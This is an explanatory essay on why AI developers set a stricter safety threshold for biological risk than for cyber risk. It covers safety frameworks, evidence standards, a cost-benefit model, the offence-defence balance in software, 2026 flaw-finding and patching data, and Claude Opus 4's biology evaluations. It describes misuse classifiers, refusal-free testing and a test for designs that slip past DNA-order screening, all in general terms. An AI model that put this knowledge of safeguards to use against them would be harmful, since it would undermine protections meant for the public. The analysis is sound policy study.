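# Why AI developers treated cyber risk less cautiously than biological risk

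## Background: two risks, safety tiers and the decision to protect

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on how they will handle models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Most of these policies cover the use of models to make biological weapons and to attack computer systems. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI switched on their stricter protections against the biological risk before they knew whether their models needed them. Neither company did so for the cyber risk.

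In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of misuse and security protections that it had not used before. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether the model required them, and that the new misuse protections covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its policy requires special safeguards before release. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution, taken without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The same document rates the model below High for cybersecurity. Anthropic had no equivalent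 level for cyber. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an outside comparison of developers' testing, lists cyber at Anthropic as tracked, "but no formal threshold".

### How a safety framework works

The research organisation METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve developers with such a policy, nine of which set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, describes this structure as "if-then" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must protect it adequately or hold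 it back. Setting the threshold in advance is meant to keep developers from paying for safeguards too soon or adding them too late.

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a terrorist, so developers test for related skills. In biology, they set questions on laboratory troubleshooting and ask specialists to find out how much useful help the model can give them. In cyber, they use capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks of many steps. Testers normally use a version of the model that does not refuse, because a real attacker might get round the refusals. OpenAI regards even these results as a lower bound, since better prompting or supporting software may bring out more ability. The results may also overstate the risk, because a model that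 does well on written questions about laboratory work may be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

Someone then has to judge what the results mean. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation, which leadership accepts or rejects. Anthropic's 2025 policy left the decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer.

A model that crosses the line moves to a higher tier of protection. One part of ASL-3 guards against misuse by customers, mainly with classifiers, which are separate models that read requests and answers and block or flag harmful ones. Anthropic also reviews conversations later, rewards people who report ways around the protections, and offers trusted access, which gives verified users abilities withheld from others. The other part of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained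 model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any protections. OpenAI's High level likewise calls for both misuse safeguards and security controls. Before releasing a model, each company must also conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

These protections have drawbacks. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic accepted that its classifiers would inevitably block some legitimate requests and moderately increase its computing costs. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its advanced models during training and testing took roughly 20% of the computing power spent on running them. The company also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security.

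### What the two risks consist of

The biological thresholds mainly concern beginners. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets its threshold, which covers all CBRN weapons, at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use one. OpenAI's High threshold is similar and covers meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. Both companies fear that many more people could do what only a few can do now. Specialists told Anthropic that such weapons projects demand a lot of skill, take a long time and often fail. They expected most of a model's contribution to come through repeated help over a long period, so the ASL-3 protections do not try to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

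OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. The higher Critical level includes models that can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

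The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the High cyber definition is vague and has a gap, because models might make human attackers far more effective well before they automate anything. The biology definition has no such gap because it measures help to a person. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, is similarly uneven. In the passages that METR reproduces, the law counts expert-level assistance with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk if enough harm could follow, whereas it counts a cyberattack when the model itself conducts it without meaningful human oversight.

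OpenAI's framework treats cyber harm as potentially severe. It tracks a risk only if five conditions are met. One is a plausible route to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Another is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI listed both cybersecurity and biology as tracked risks, so any explanation of its 2025 decisions that treats cyber as a minor danger must account for this policy.

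### Uplift, marginal risk and dual use

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something. Its size depends on which other tools the person is assumed to have without the model. OpenAI's biology threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's policy used a fixed 2023 baseline. Microsoft and Meta compare a new model with what is available now, including other AI models.

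The moving comparison measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools and other models. It is appealing because withholding something that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If five models come out in turn and each helps an attacker slightly more than the last, none adds much risk compared with its predecessor, but the fifth may add much more compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, but only if doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

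Both fields are dual-use, meaning they can be used to protect or to harm. Knowledge that speeds up drug discovery can also make weapons easier to develop, and the skill of finding software flaws helps both people who repair them and people who exploit them. In biology, OpenAI sorted requests by danger. It trained ChatGPT agent to refuse anything that amounted to weapons work and to withhold detailed, practical help on riskier dual-use topics, while still explaining general science. Vetted researchers could apply for the detailed help. Whether a developer could sort security requests in the same way is disputed.

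### Two standards of evidence

Tests rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a policy needs a rule for cases of doubt. Under a rule-out standard, the developer applies safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold. Under a proof-of-crossing standard, the developer applies them only once evidence shows that the model has reached the threshold. An inconclusive test result therefore leads to safeguards under the first standard but not the second.

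Anthropic's 2025 policy used a rule-out standard. To keep a model on ordinary protections, the company had to:

- identify the likely routes to harm;
- produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out;
- estimate how far the results might improve before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a capability threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. According to a footnote, there could be a period, possibly a long one, when models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but Anthropic still cannot exclude the risk. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 during such a period. In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger thezvi wrote approvingly that "what matters is what we can rule out, not what we can rule in."

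OpenAI's framework came closer to requiring proof that a model had crossed the High threshold. If a model's test scores stayed below levels set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group could conclude that the model was not High and recommend nothing further. But the group could also weigh other evidence or ask for deeper study, and the July 2025 decision on biology leaned clearly towards treating a model as High unless that could be ruled out.

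A rule-out standard applies only where a policy sets a threshold for the developer to rule out. Anthropic's policy had no such threshold for cyber and promised only continuing assessment. OpenAI had one, and in time treated it much as it had treated biology. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. By August 2026, OpenAI was saying in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. Anthropic had meanwhile changed its approach. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) asks developers for a "strong argument" that risk is low and no longer bases its recommendations on safety levels, though the company keeps its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons.

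### When protection pays

Whether it makes sense to protect a model on suspicion alone depends on the harm that protection could prevent and the burdens it would impose. The simple rule below is meant to help sort the arguments and is not any developer's policy.

Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, and L the loss to expect if it is dangerous and stands unprotected. Let r be the share of that loss that safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards, including the benefits that users lose. Without safeguards the expected loss is p × L. With them it is p × (1 − r) × L, plus C, which the developer and its users pay whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. Safeguards are worth having when the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

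p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, C/(rL). Safeguards are worth their cost when the chance of danger is higher than this. The numbers in the table are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| Case | C | r | L | Break-even probability | Protect at a 10% suspicion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss, cheap safeguards | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 2% | Yes |
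| Smaller loss, cheap safeguards | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 20% | No |
| Smaller loss, costly safeguards | 4 | 0.5 | 10 | 80% | No |

A developer with a 10% suspicion about each of two models could therefore consistently protect one and not the other. In the last row, it would want something close to proof before acting, so a developer may demand proof simply because protection has a high cost and the loss it would prevent is modest.

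The usual reasons for treating cyber risk less cautiously are claims about these quantities. If cyber skills help defenders, restricting them gives up that benefit, which raises C. Wide access may also lower L if defenders use it to fix flaws before attackers find them. Another reason given is that one cyber incident does limited damage. This claim also concerns L, which covers all the harm done while the model is unprotected, so many moderate attacks can together make L large.

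If attackers already have good tools, the model adds less harm, so L shrinks again. The value of r also shrinks, because a blocked attacker can use those tools instead. A classifier that cannot distinguish defenders from attackers must either allow both, which lowers r, or block both, which raises C.

The formula also doesn't show the effect of timing. A developer that expects to see small harms before large ones can wait, watch and add protection later, which reduces the loss from not acting today. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this point about both biology and cyber, for models that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw. The point therefore doesn't by itself justify treating the two risks differently.

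The charge that developers held the two risks to unequal standards of evidence is about how likely danger had to be before they added protections. Unequal treatment is defensible if the break-even probabilities, above which protections are worthwhile, are far apart for the two risks, and arbitrary if they are close. In the documents announcing their 2025 decisions, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a figure for how likely it thought its model was to be dangerous in either field, or for how likely would have been enough to justify protections.

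## Anthropic's policy and the argument from defence

Anthropic briefly explained in its Responsible Scaling Policy why it treated cyber differently from CBRN weapons. It set a threshold for CBRN weapons partly because it saw no sign that defences would improve to match the danger. It did not set one for cyber, partly because it thought the same skills might help defenders. In 2026, AI models began finding thousands of software flaws, which makes it possible to check how much defenders have gained.

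### The wording in May 2025

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In it, Anthropic justified the CBRN threshold by arguing that a model reaching it could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass harm, and that there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities".

Anthropic listed cyber operations in a separate table for abilities that might need more than ordinary protections but had no threshold yet. It was the only entry, and it covered the ability to greatly strengthen or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-days or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic accepted that such abilities might call for ASL-3, but thought that by the time models had them, evidence might show ASL-3 to be unnecessary, for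 example because defenders might be able to use similar abilities.

Instead of setting a threshold, Anthropic promised to consult experts on how models could both worsen and reduce cyber threats, and to consider tiered access or a phased release for models with advanced cyber skills. Its cyber tests could take place before or after release, whereas the rule-out standard for CBRN applied before release.

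Anthropic handled its uncertainty about defence in opposite ways in the two fields. It set a threshold for biology without knowing that defences would fall behind, because it had no reason to expect them to keep up. It put off setting one for cyber because defenders might come out ahead. The difference makes sense if defenders were much more likely to benefit in cyber than in biology. Anthropic may well have believed this, since it based its priorities on commissioned research, expert discussions and forecasts, but it did not set out the evidence in the policy.

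Another reason the policy gives for waiting is that the right cyber threshold and safeguards were still unclear. The same was partly true of CBRN. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific CBRN threshold, so it kept a confidential list of worrying abilities to guide its decisions. For the automation of AI research, it used an easier test as an early checkpoint, which was whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic could have tried either method for cyber.

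### How the treatment of cyber changed

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) named CBRN and cyber threats together as examples of catastrophic misuse. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. This test was the same for every field, so dangerous cyber skills could have put a model at ASL-3 just as dangerous biological skills could. Anthropic could release such a model only if leading experts had tried and failed to get help from it with causing a catastrophe, including through cyberattacks and extreme CBRN threats.

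Anthropic was already developing biological tests with outside specialists and expected to do similar work on cyber "in the near future". For both fields, it planned to work out how an attack might unfold, then which abilities would make an attack much more likely, and then how to measure those abilities.

The 2023 version also took defence into account, in a footnote that allowed Anthropic to move a model back down from ASL-3 if "biological or cyber defenses" advanced. In both fields, defences had to improve before Anthropic relaxed its protections. A year later, the prospect of better defence was enough for Anthropic to delay a cyber threshold.

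The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, criticised the 2023 policy as too general. Its *Responsible Scaling* recommended separate thresholds for particular risks, such as biological misuse and cyber misuse. Anthropic separated the two in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the general test for misuse with a CBRN threshold but set none for cyber, which it moved to "ongoing assessment" in wording that version 2.2 kept. It also added a threshold for automated AI research.

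Anthropic did not explain the move. In its list of changes, it said it dropped another trigger, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, because it no longer thought that ability required ASL-3. The list has no entry on cyber. When Anthropic announced the new version, it also left out cyber and described only the CBRN and AI research thresholds.

The next two updates did not change the cyber entry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) added a higher CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, and version 2.2 narrowed the kinds of insider that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, is dated 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). By then, the "ongoing assessment" had run for sixteen months without producing a cyber threshold.

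### Why software might favour the defender

Anthropic mentioned defensive use only in passing, but the argument behind it is an old one in computer security. An attacker and a defender both begin by finding a flaw. The attacker then has to turn it into a working attack, while the defender has to repair it. Once someone has written the repair, or patch, the software's maker can send it to every user at almost no cost, and attackers can no longer use the flaw against anyone who installs the patch. Each version of a program has a limited number of flaws, so defenders who keep finding and fixing them should leave attackers with fewer.

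Bruce Schneier, a security expert, made a version of this argument in *Machine Learning Will Transform How We Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2018). He accepted that automated flaw-finding would help both attackers and defenders, but thought software developers would gain the most, because they can search their own code before they release it. Flaws they fix at that stage never reach users, so nobody has to install a patch.

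Biology has no close equivalent. Researchers have to develop a vaccine or treatment and test it on volunteers, then manufacturers have to produce it and health workers have to deliver it person by person. Regulators authorised the first widely tested COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. A new pathogen can spread around the world in much less time.

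Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) support part of this contrast. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, they concluded that publishing software flaws often favours defence, but warned against assuming that the same holds for AI research. Their warning applies to Anthropic's argument because a program's maintainers learn from a flaw report what to fix, whereas releasing a model gives everyone a way to look for flaws, and the maintainers may learn nothing about what an attacker finds with it.

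Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) addressed the effect of better tools more directly in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They modelled what happens as both sides invest more in a conflict, and one of their examples was attacks through software flaws. More investment helped the attacker at first, and the defender once both sides were investing heavily. This is because two sides that each find only a few of the flaws mostly find different ones, so most of the flaws the attacker finds stay open. The overlap grows as both sides find more, and by the time each finds nearly all of the flaws, the defender has closed most of those the attacker finds.

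A simplified calculation shows how much this depends on repairs. Suppose a program has n flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability a, and a defender finds each one with probability d, independently of the attacker. Let f be the share of the defender's finds for which users install a fix before an attack. The number of flaws that the attacker can expect to use is:

n × a × (1 − d × f)

If both sides have the same tool, a and d are equal. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws, using invented values.

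| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if users install all fixes in time | If they install half in time | If they install a tenth in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 48 |
| 80% | 16 | 48 | 74 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 90 |

If users install every fix in time, improving a shared tool helps the attacker until the tool finds half of the flaws, and then hurts the attacker, as Garfinkel and Dafoe would predict. If users install fewer than half of the fixes in time, a better shared tool always leaves the attacker with more usable flaws. But if only defenders get the better tool, they find more flaws while the attacker finds the same number as before, so the attacker has fewer usable flaws as long as users install some fixes in time.

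Real flaws differ in seriousness, and programmers keep adding new ones. Two people using the same model also tend to find the same flaws, which makes the defender's repairs more valuable than the calculation suggests. Even so, the calculation shows that the argument from defence works only if defenders have access to the models, find the flaws that attackers would have found, and get fixes onto people's computers in time.

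### Access and discovery

When Anthropic wrote the cyber entry, the benefit to defenders was mostly a forecast. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that this changed quickly. Language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test of flaw-finding, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Maintainers of open-source projects had been getting mostly worthless AI-written reports and began to get good ones.

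Firefox is a good example of the benefit. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Firefox is close to the ideal case for the argument, since Mozilla has its own security staff and the browser normally updates itself.

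Defenders could get this help without unrestricted public access. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic has given selected organisations its strongest flaw-finding models since April 2026. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company merged Glasswing with its scheme for verified security professionals in October, creating three tiers of access. Open-source projects can also ask Anthropic to scan their code for free, so maintainers can benefit without access to the strongest model.

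Some evidence suggests that separate searchers find the same flaws. VulnCheck, a security company, noticed in June 2026 that maintainers had released several patches before Anthropic reported the flaws to them. Another security company, AISLE, had found one flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. If defenders find the same flaws as each other, attackers with similar tools probably find them too, which makes each repair more valuable and any delay more dangerous.

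VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) later used a weaker sign of overlap. It counted about 1,670 entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's public record, up from two in September. Its author, Patrick Garrity, took this as a sign that others were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Flaws that outsiders had already found may be among the 419 entries that Anthropic withdrew, but that total also includes entries withdrawn for other reasons.

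### From a finding to a fix

Repairs have lagged far behind discovery. Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The figures for 22 May come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post on a security mailing list, except the figure for possible flaws, which comes from VulnCheck. The figures for 2 November come from Anthropic (2026).

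| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. These figures make maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports were only weeks old in November. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an independent check, so some do not describe real flaws.

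A smaller figure also circulated in November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported Garrity's count of 217 flaws marked as fixed, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explained why this count is lower than Anthropic's 629. Garrity counted entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Anthropic's number is therefore the better measure of repairs. Both counts leave out what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products under Glasswing. Cornelißen also pointed out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may help explain the company's harsh tone.

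Much of the delay comes before repairs begin, because somebody has to check that each flaw is real and work out how serious it is. By October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and it called itself "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, though Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it.

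Skipping this check moves the work to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow its reports down so that they had time to design patches. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to Poireault, Stenberg had assessed 34 of them by early November. Of those 34, VulnCheck lists 19 as not security flaws, six as low severity and nine as still awaiting a decision. Cornelißen reported that in late October curl stopped accepting private reports of low and medium severity and asked people to post them publicly, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

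Careful checking can produce much better results on a small scale. Cornelißen runs an AI-assisted search that had reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 80% of them. The team verifies every finding and supplies evidence that maintainers can reproduce, which takes time and limits how many flaws it can report. Cornelißen has an interest in presenting the project well, but the result fits Anthropic's account of its bottleneck.

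AI might eventually write the patches as well. In mid-2026, security researchers at the password company 1Password tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate, often closing only some of the routes or writing code that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. Six hard cases cannot show how well models patch ordinary flaws, but defenders most need to fix serious flaws in complicated code.

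Large companies can repair flaws much faster than volunteer projects can. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reported that Microsoft patched more flaws in October alone than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume. Microsoft controls its own code and pays people to repair it, so its pace is a poor guide to what a volunteer project can manage.

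### From a fix to a protected computer

A patch protects only the users who install it. Anthropic warned that its count of patched flaws does not show how many users have the fix. A new patch can temporarily increase the danger, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* allows the company to delay publishing the details of a flaw when a patch is unusually hard to roll out or affects unusually many systems.

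Organisations are often slow to install patches, even for vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. In October 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by Moody's, the credit-rating company, that such vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. Patching some hospital equipment and industrial machinery takes far longer, because its owners cannot easily switch it off or its maker no longer supplies updates.

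Rushing to patch flaws can itself cause outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) covered a run of failures between 11 and 17 November that affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. The US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Nobody has shown that the other outages had the same cause, and Microsoft denied that AI had caused its outage. Still, the one confirmed case shows that organisations cannot safely patch flaws as fast as AI can find them.

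So far, attackers have exploited only a small share of the flaws that AI has found. They are known to have exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. The number is low partly because Anthropic keeps the details private while maintainers work on a fix. Clubic reported that more than 100,000 new flaws from all sources had been recorded by mid-November, and VulnCheck credited AI with most of the increase over 2025 (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). The share that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%.

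These figures can support either side. The low and steady share of flaws that are exploited suggests that attacks have not risen in step with discoveries. But the total has more than doubled, so a steady 1.4% means that the number of exploited flaws has more than doubled too. And if attackers would never have used most of the flaws that AI finds, fixing them prevents less harm than the totals suggest. Measuring the benefit to defenders would require an estimate of how many attacks the repairs prevented, which none of these counts includes.

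The 2026 figures support the first half of the argument from defence much better than the second. Defenders with access to AI find important flaws, and well-funded defenders such as Mozilla and Microsoft can fix them quickly. But in much of the open-source software that everyone else relies on, flaws are being fixed far more slowly than they are found.

### Defensive uses of biology

Biology also has defensive uses, and critics can reasonably ask why those uses did not count against a CBRN threshold. A model that can explain how viruses evade the immune system may help researchers design vaccines or treatments. In 2023 Anthropic itself used biology as an example of a benefit it could not separate from the danger, and suggested giving a small group of vetted cancer researchers access to potentially harmful abilities.

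The usual reply is that a biological defence can be just as valuable as a patch but takes months or years to reach people, and an attacker can strike before then. This is a good reason to expect less protection from biological defence in an emergency. It applies less to defences that people can put in place beforehand, such as better ventilation, stockpiles of protective masks and routine monitoring of sewage for new pathogens. These work against many diseases, so people can prepare them without knowing which one is coming.

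The evidence from 2026 also makes the difference in speed look smaller than the argument assumes. A patch can reach millions of computers in a day, but defenders may need months to get from discovering a flaw to installing the patch. The main obstacles in software are a shortage of skilled people and the difficulty of updating live systems, and better AI could reduce both. AI can do less to shorten clinical trials of vaccines, because developers have to wait for human bodies to respond. The contrast therefore still holds to some degree, and it may grow if AI becomes good at checking and repairing code.

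### Open access and the missing threshold

The argument from defence could justify either giving everyone access to a model's cyber skills or having no cyber threshold, and the evidence bears differently on each.

Open access has the advantage of including defenders who might fail verification. Verification schemes favour large, well-known organisations, so a small company's only technician or an independent researcher may struggle to qualify, and many of these people do useful defensive work. But the maintainers and makers of widely used software are best placed to fix a flaw for everyone, and they are fairly easy to identify. Anthropic reached many of them through Glasswing and free scans. While repairs lag behind discovery, giving attackers the same tool as these defenders increases the number of flaws that attackers can exploit. On the present evidence, the tool's defensive value is a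 stronger reason to give defenders a head start than to give everyone access at once.

The argument from defence makes a weaker case for having no threshold. A threshold does not have to lead to a ban, because the protections it triggers can still allow defenders access. Anthropic already allowed trusted access under ASL-3, so it could have set a cyber threshold and made the same exception for maintainers and security teams. It had also listed tiered access among the measures to consider for cyber.

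A supporter of the policy could answer that Anthropic might have set a 2024 threshold at the wrong level. If it was too low, Anthropic would have had to put classifiers on ordinary security work for little benefit, and might have found it awkward to loosen the rule later. This is a fair argument for a provisional threshold, or for an early checkpoint like the one Anthropic used for AI research. But the argument depends on how hard cyber danger is to measure, and would apply just as well if the skills were of no use to defenders.

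## Claude Opus 4: protections for biology only

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested it in biology and cyber, but only biology had a threshold for judging the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers these tests for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it.

Anthropic had partly made its decision before it had the test results. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready in time and expected to improve them through use. The tests still mattered, because Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on them and stayed on ordinary protections.

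Anthropic tested versions of each model from several stages of training, including some without safety training, and compiled all their scores into a report for its decision-makers. One team wrote the report and another criticised it before the final decision.

### The biology tests

Most of the tests were rule-out tests. A poor score on such a test shows that a model is below the threshold, but a good score does not show that it is above. To show that a model is above the threshold, Anthropic needs rule-in tests, which are harder to run and usually involve trials with people.

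One such trial asked people to plan, on paper, how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of steps. The internet group averaged 25%, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%, though every participant made critical errors. Anthropic expresses uplift as the ratio of a group's score to the internet group's score, which was 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4.

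Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. This was reasonable because the groups were so small. The averages for the internet and Claude Opus 4 groups each have a margin of 13 percentage points, and at the extremes of those margins the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

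Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models. They reported that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, though it still made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

The remaining tests needed no human participants, apart from earlier baseline scores:

- Two long virology tasks asked the model, working as an agent with software tools, to design the process for obtaining a virus and write the laboratory instructions.
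- The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks how to solve problems in laboratory work, often with images. The model must pick every correct statement and no wrong ones.
- Deloitte wrote 33 questions about biological weapons and compared the models' answers with those of specialists with doctorates.
- A DNA-ordering test asked for designs that would both assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders.
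- Four parts of LAB-Bench, a public test of research skills, covered figures, protocols, DNA sequences and cloning.

| Test | Line set in advance | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 |
| Questioning by specialists | None | Substantially more risk at some stages |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% |
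| Virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line |
| Weapons knowledge | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
| DNA ordering | One workable design that evades several checks | None |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four parts | Three of four |

Claude Opus 4 crossed Anthropic's threshold on only two of these tests, the first virology task and the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already crossed the threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test without receiving ASL-3 protections, so the new evidence came mainly from the planning trial, the virology tasks and the specialists. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

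Anthropic wrote that the virology results raised its concern, but it did not treat the 83% result as proof that the model had crossed the CBRN threshold, even though 83% was above a cutoff meant to identify models that had. The company was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theory, and it relied on an unpublished probabilistic model to estimate how much real help a given test score implied. It could not show that the model was below the threshold, because results were strong on some tests and weak on others, and it had no reliable way to estimate real-world danger from either.

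Anthropic was less strict with Claude Sonnet 4. The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation. Anthropic noted that these scores were below the rule-in threshold and, after weighing the other tests, ruled out ASL-3. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, objected that a model is not safe just because it is weaker than Claude Opus 4. The published scores support this objection, since they do not show at what capability level between the two models the danger begins.

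Anthropic was more confident that Claude Opus 4 fell short of the higher CBRN threshold, which covers help to state weapons programmes. The model did about as well as Claude Sonnet 3.7 on unusual bioengineering questions and scored below the lower limit on four of six computational tasks. An expert who questioned it for two days found little improvement.

Almost all the public evidence for the decision concerned biological risk. Anthropic ran no tests of its own for chemical risks and drew on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish those results.

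### How well the tests measured weapons risk

In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined eight developers' biology tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They found no strong evidence in the tests that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons.

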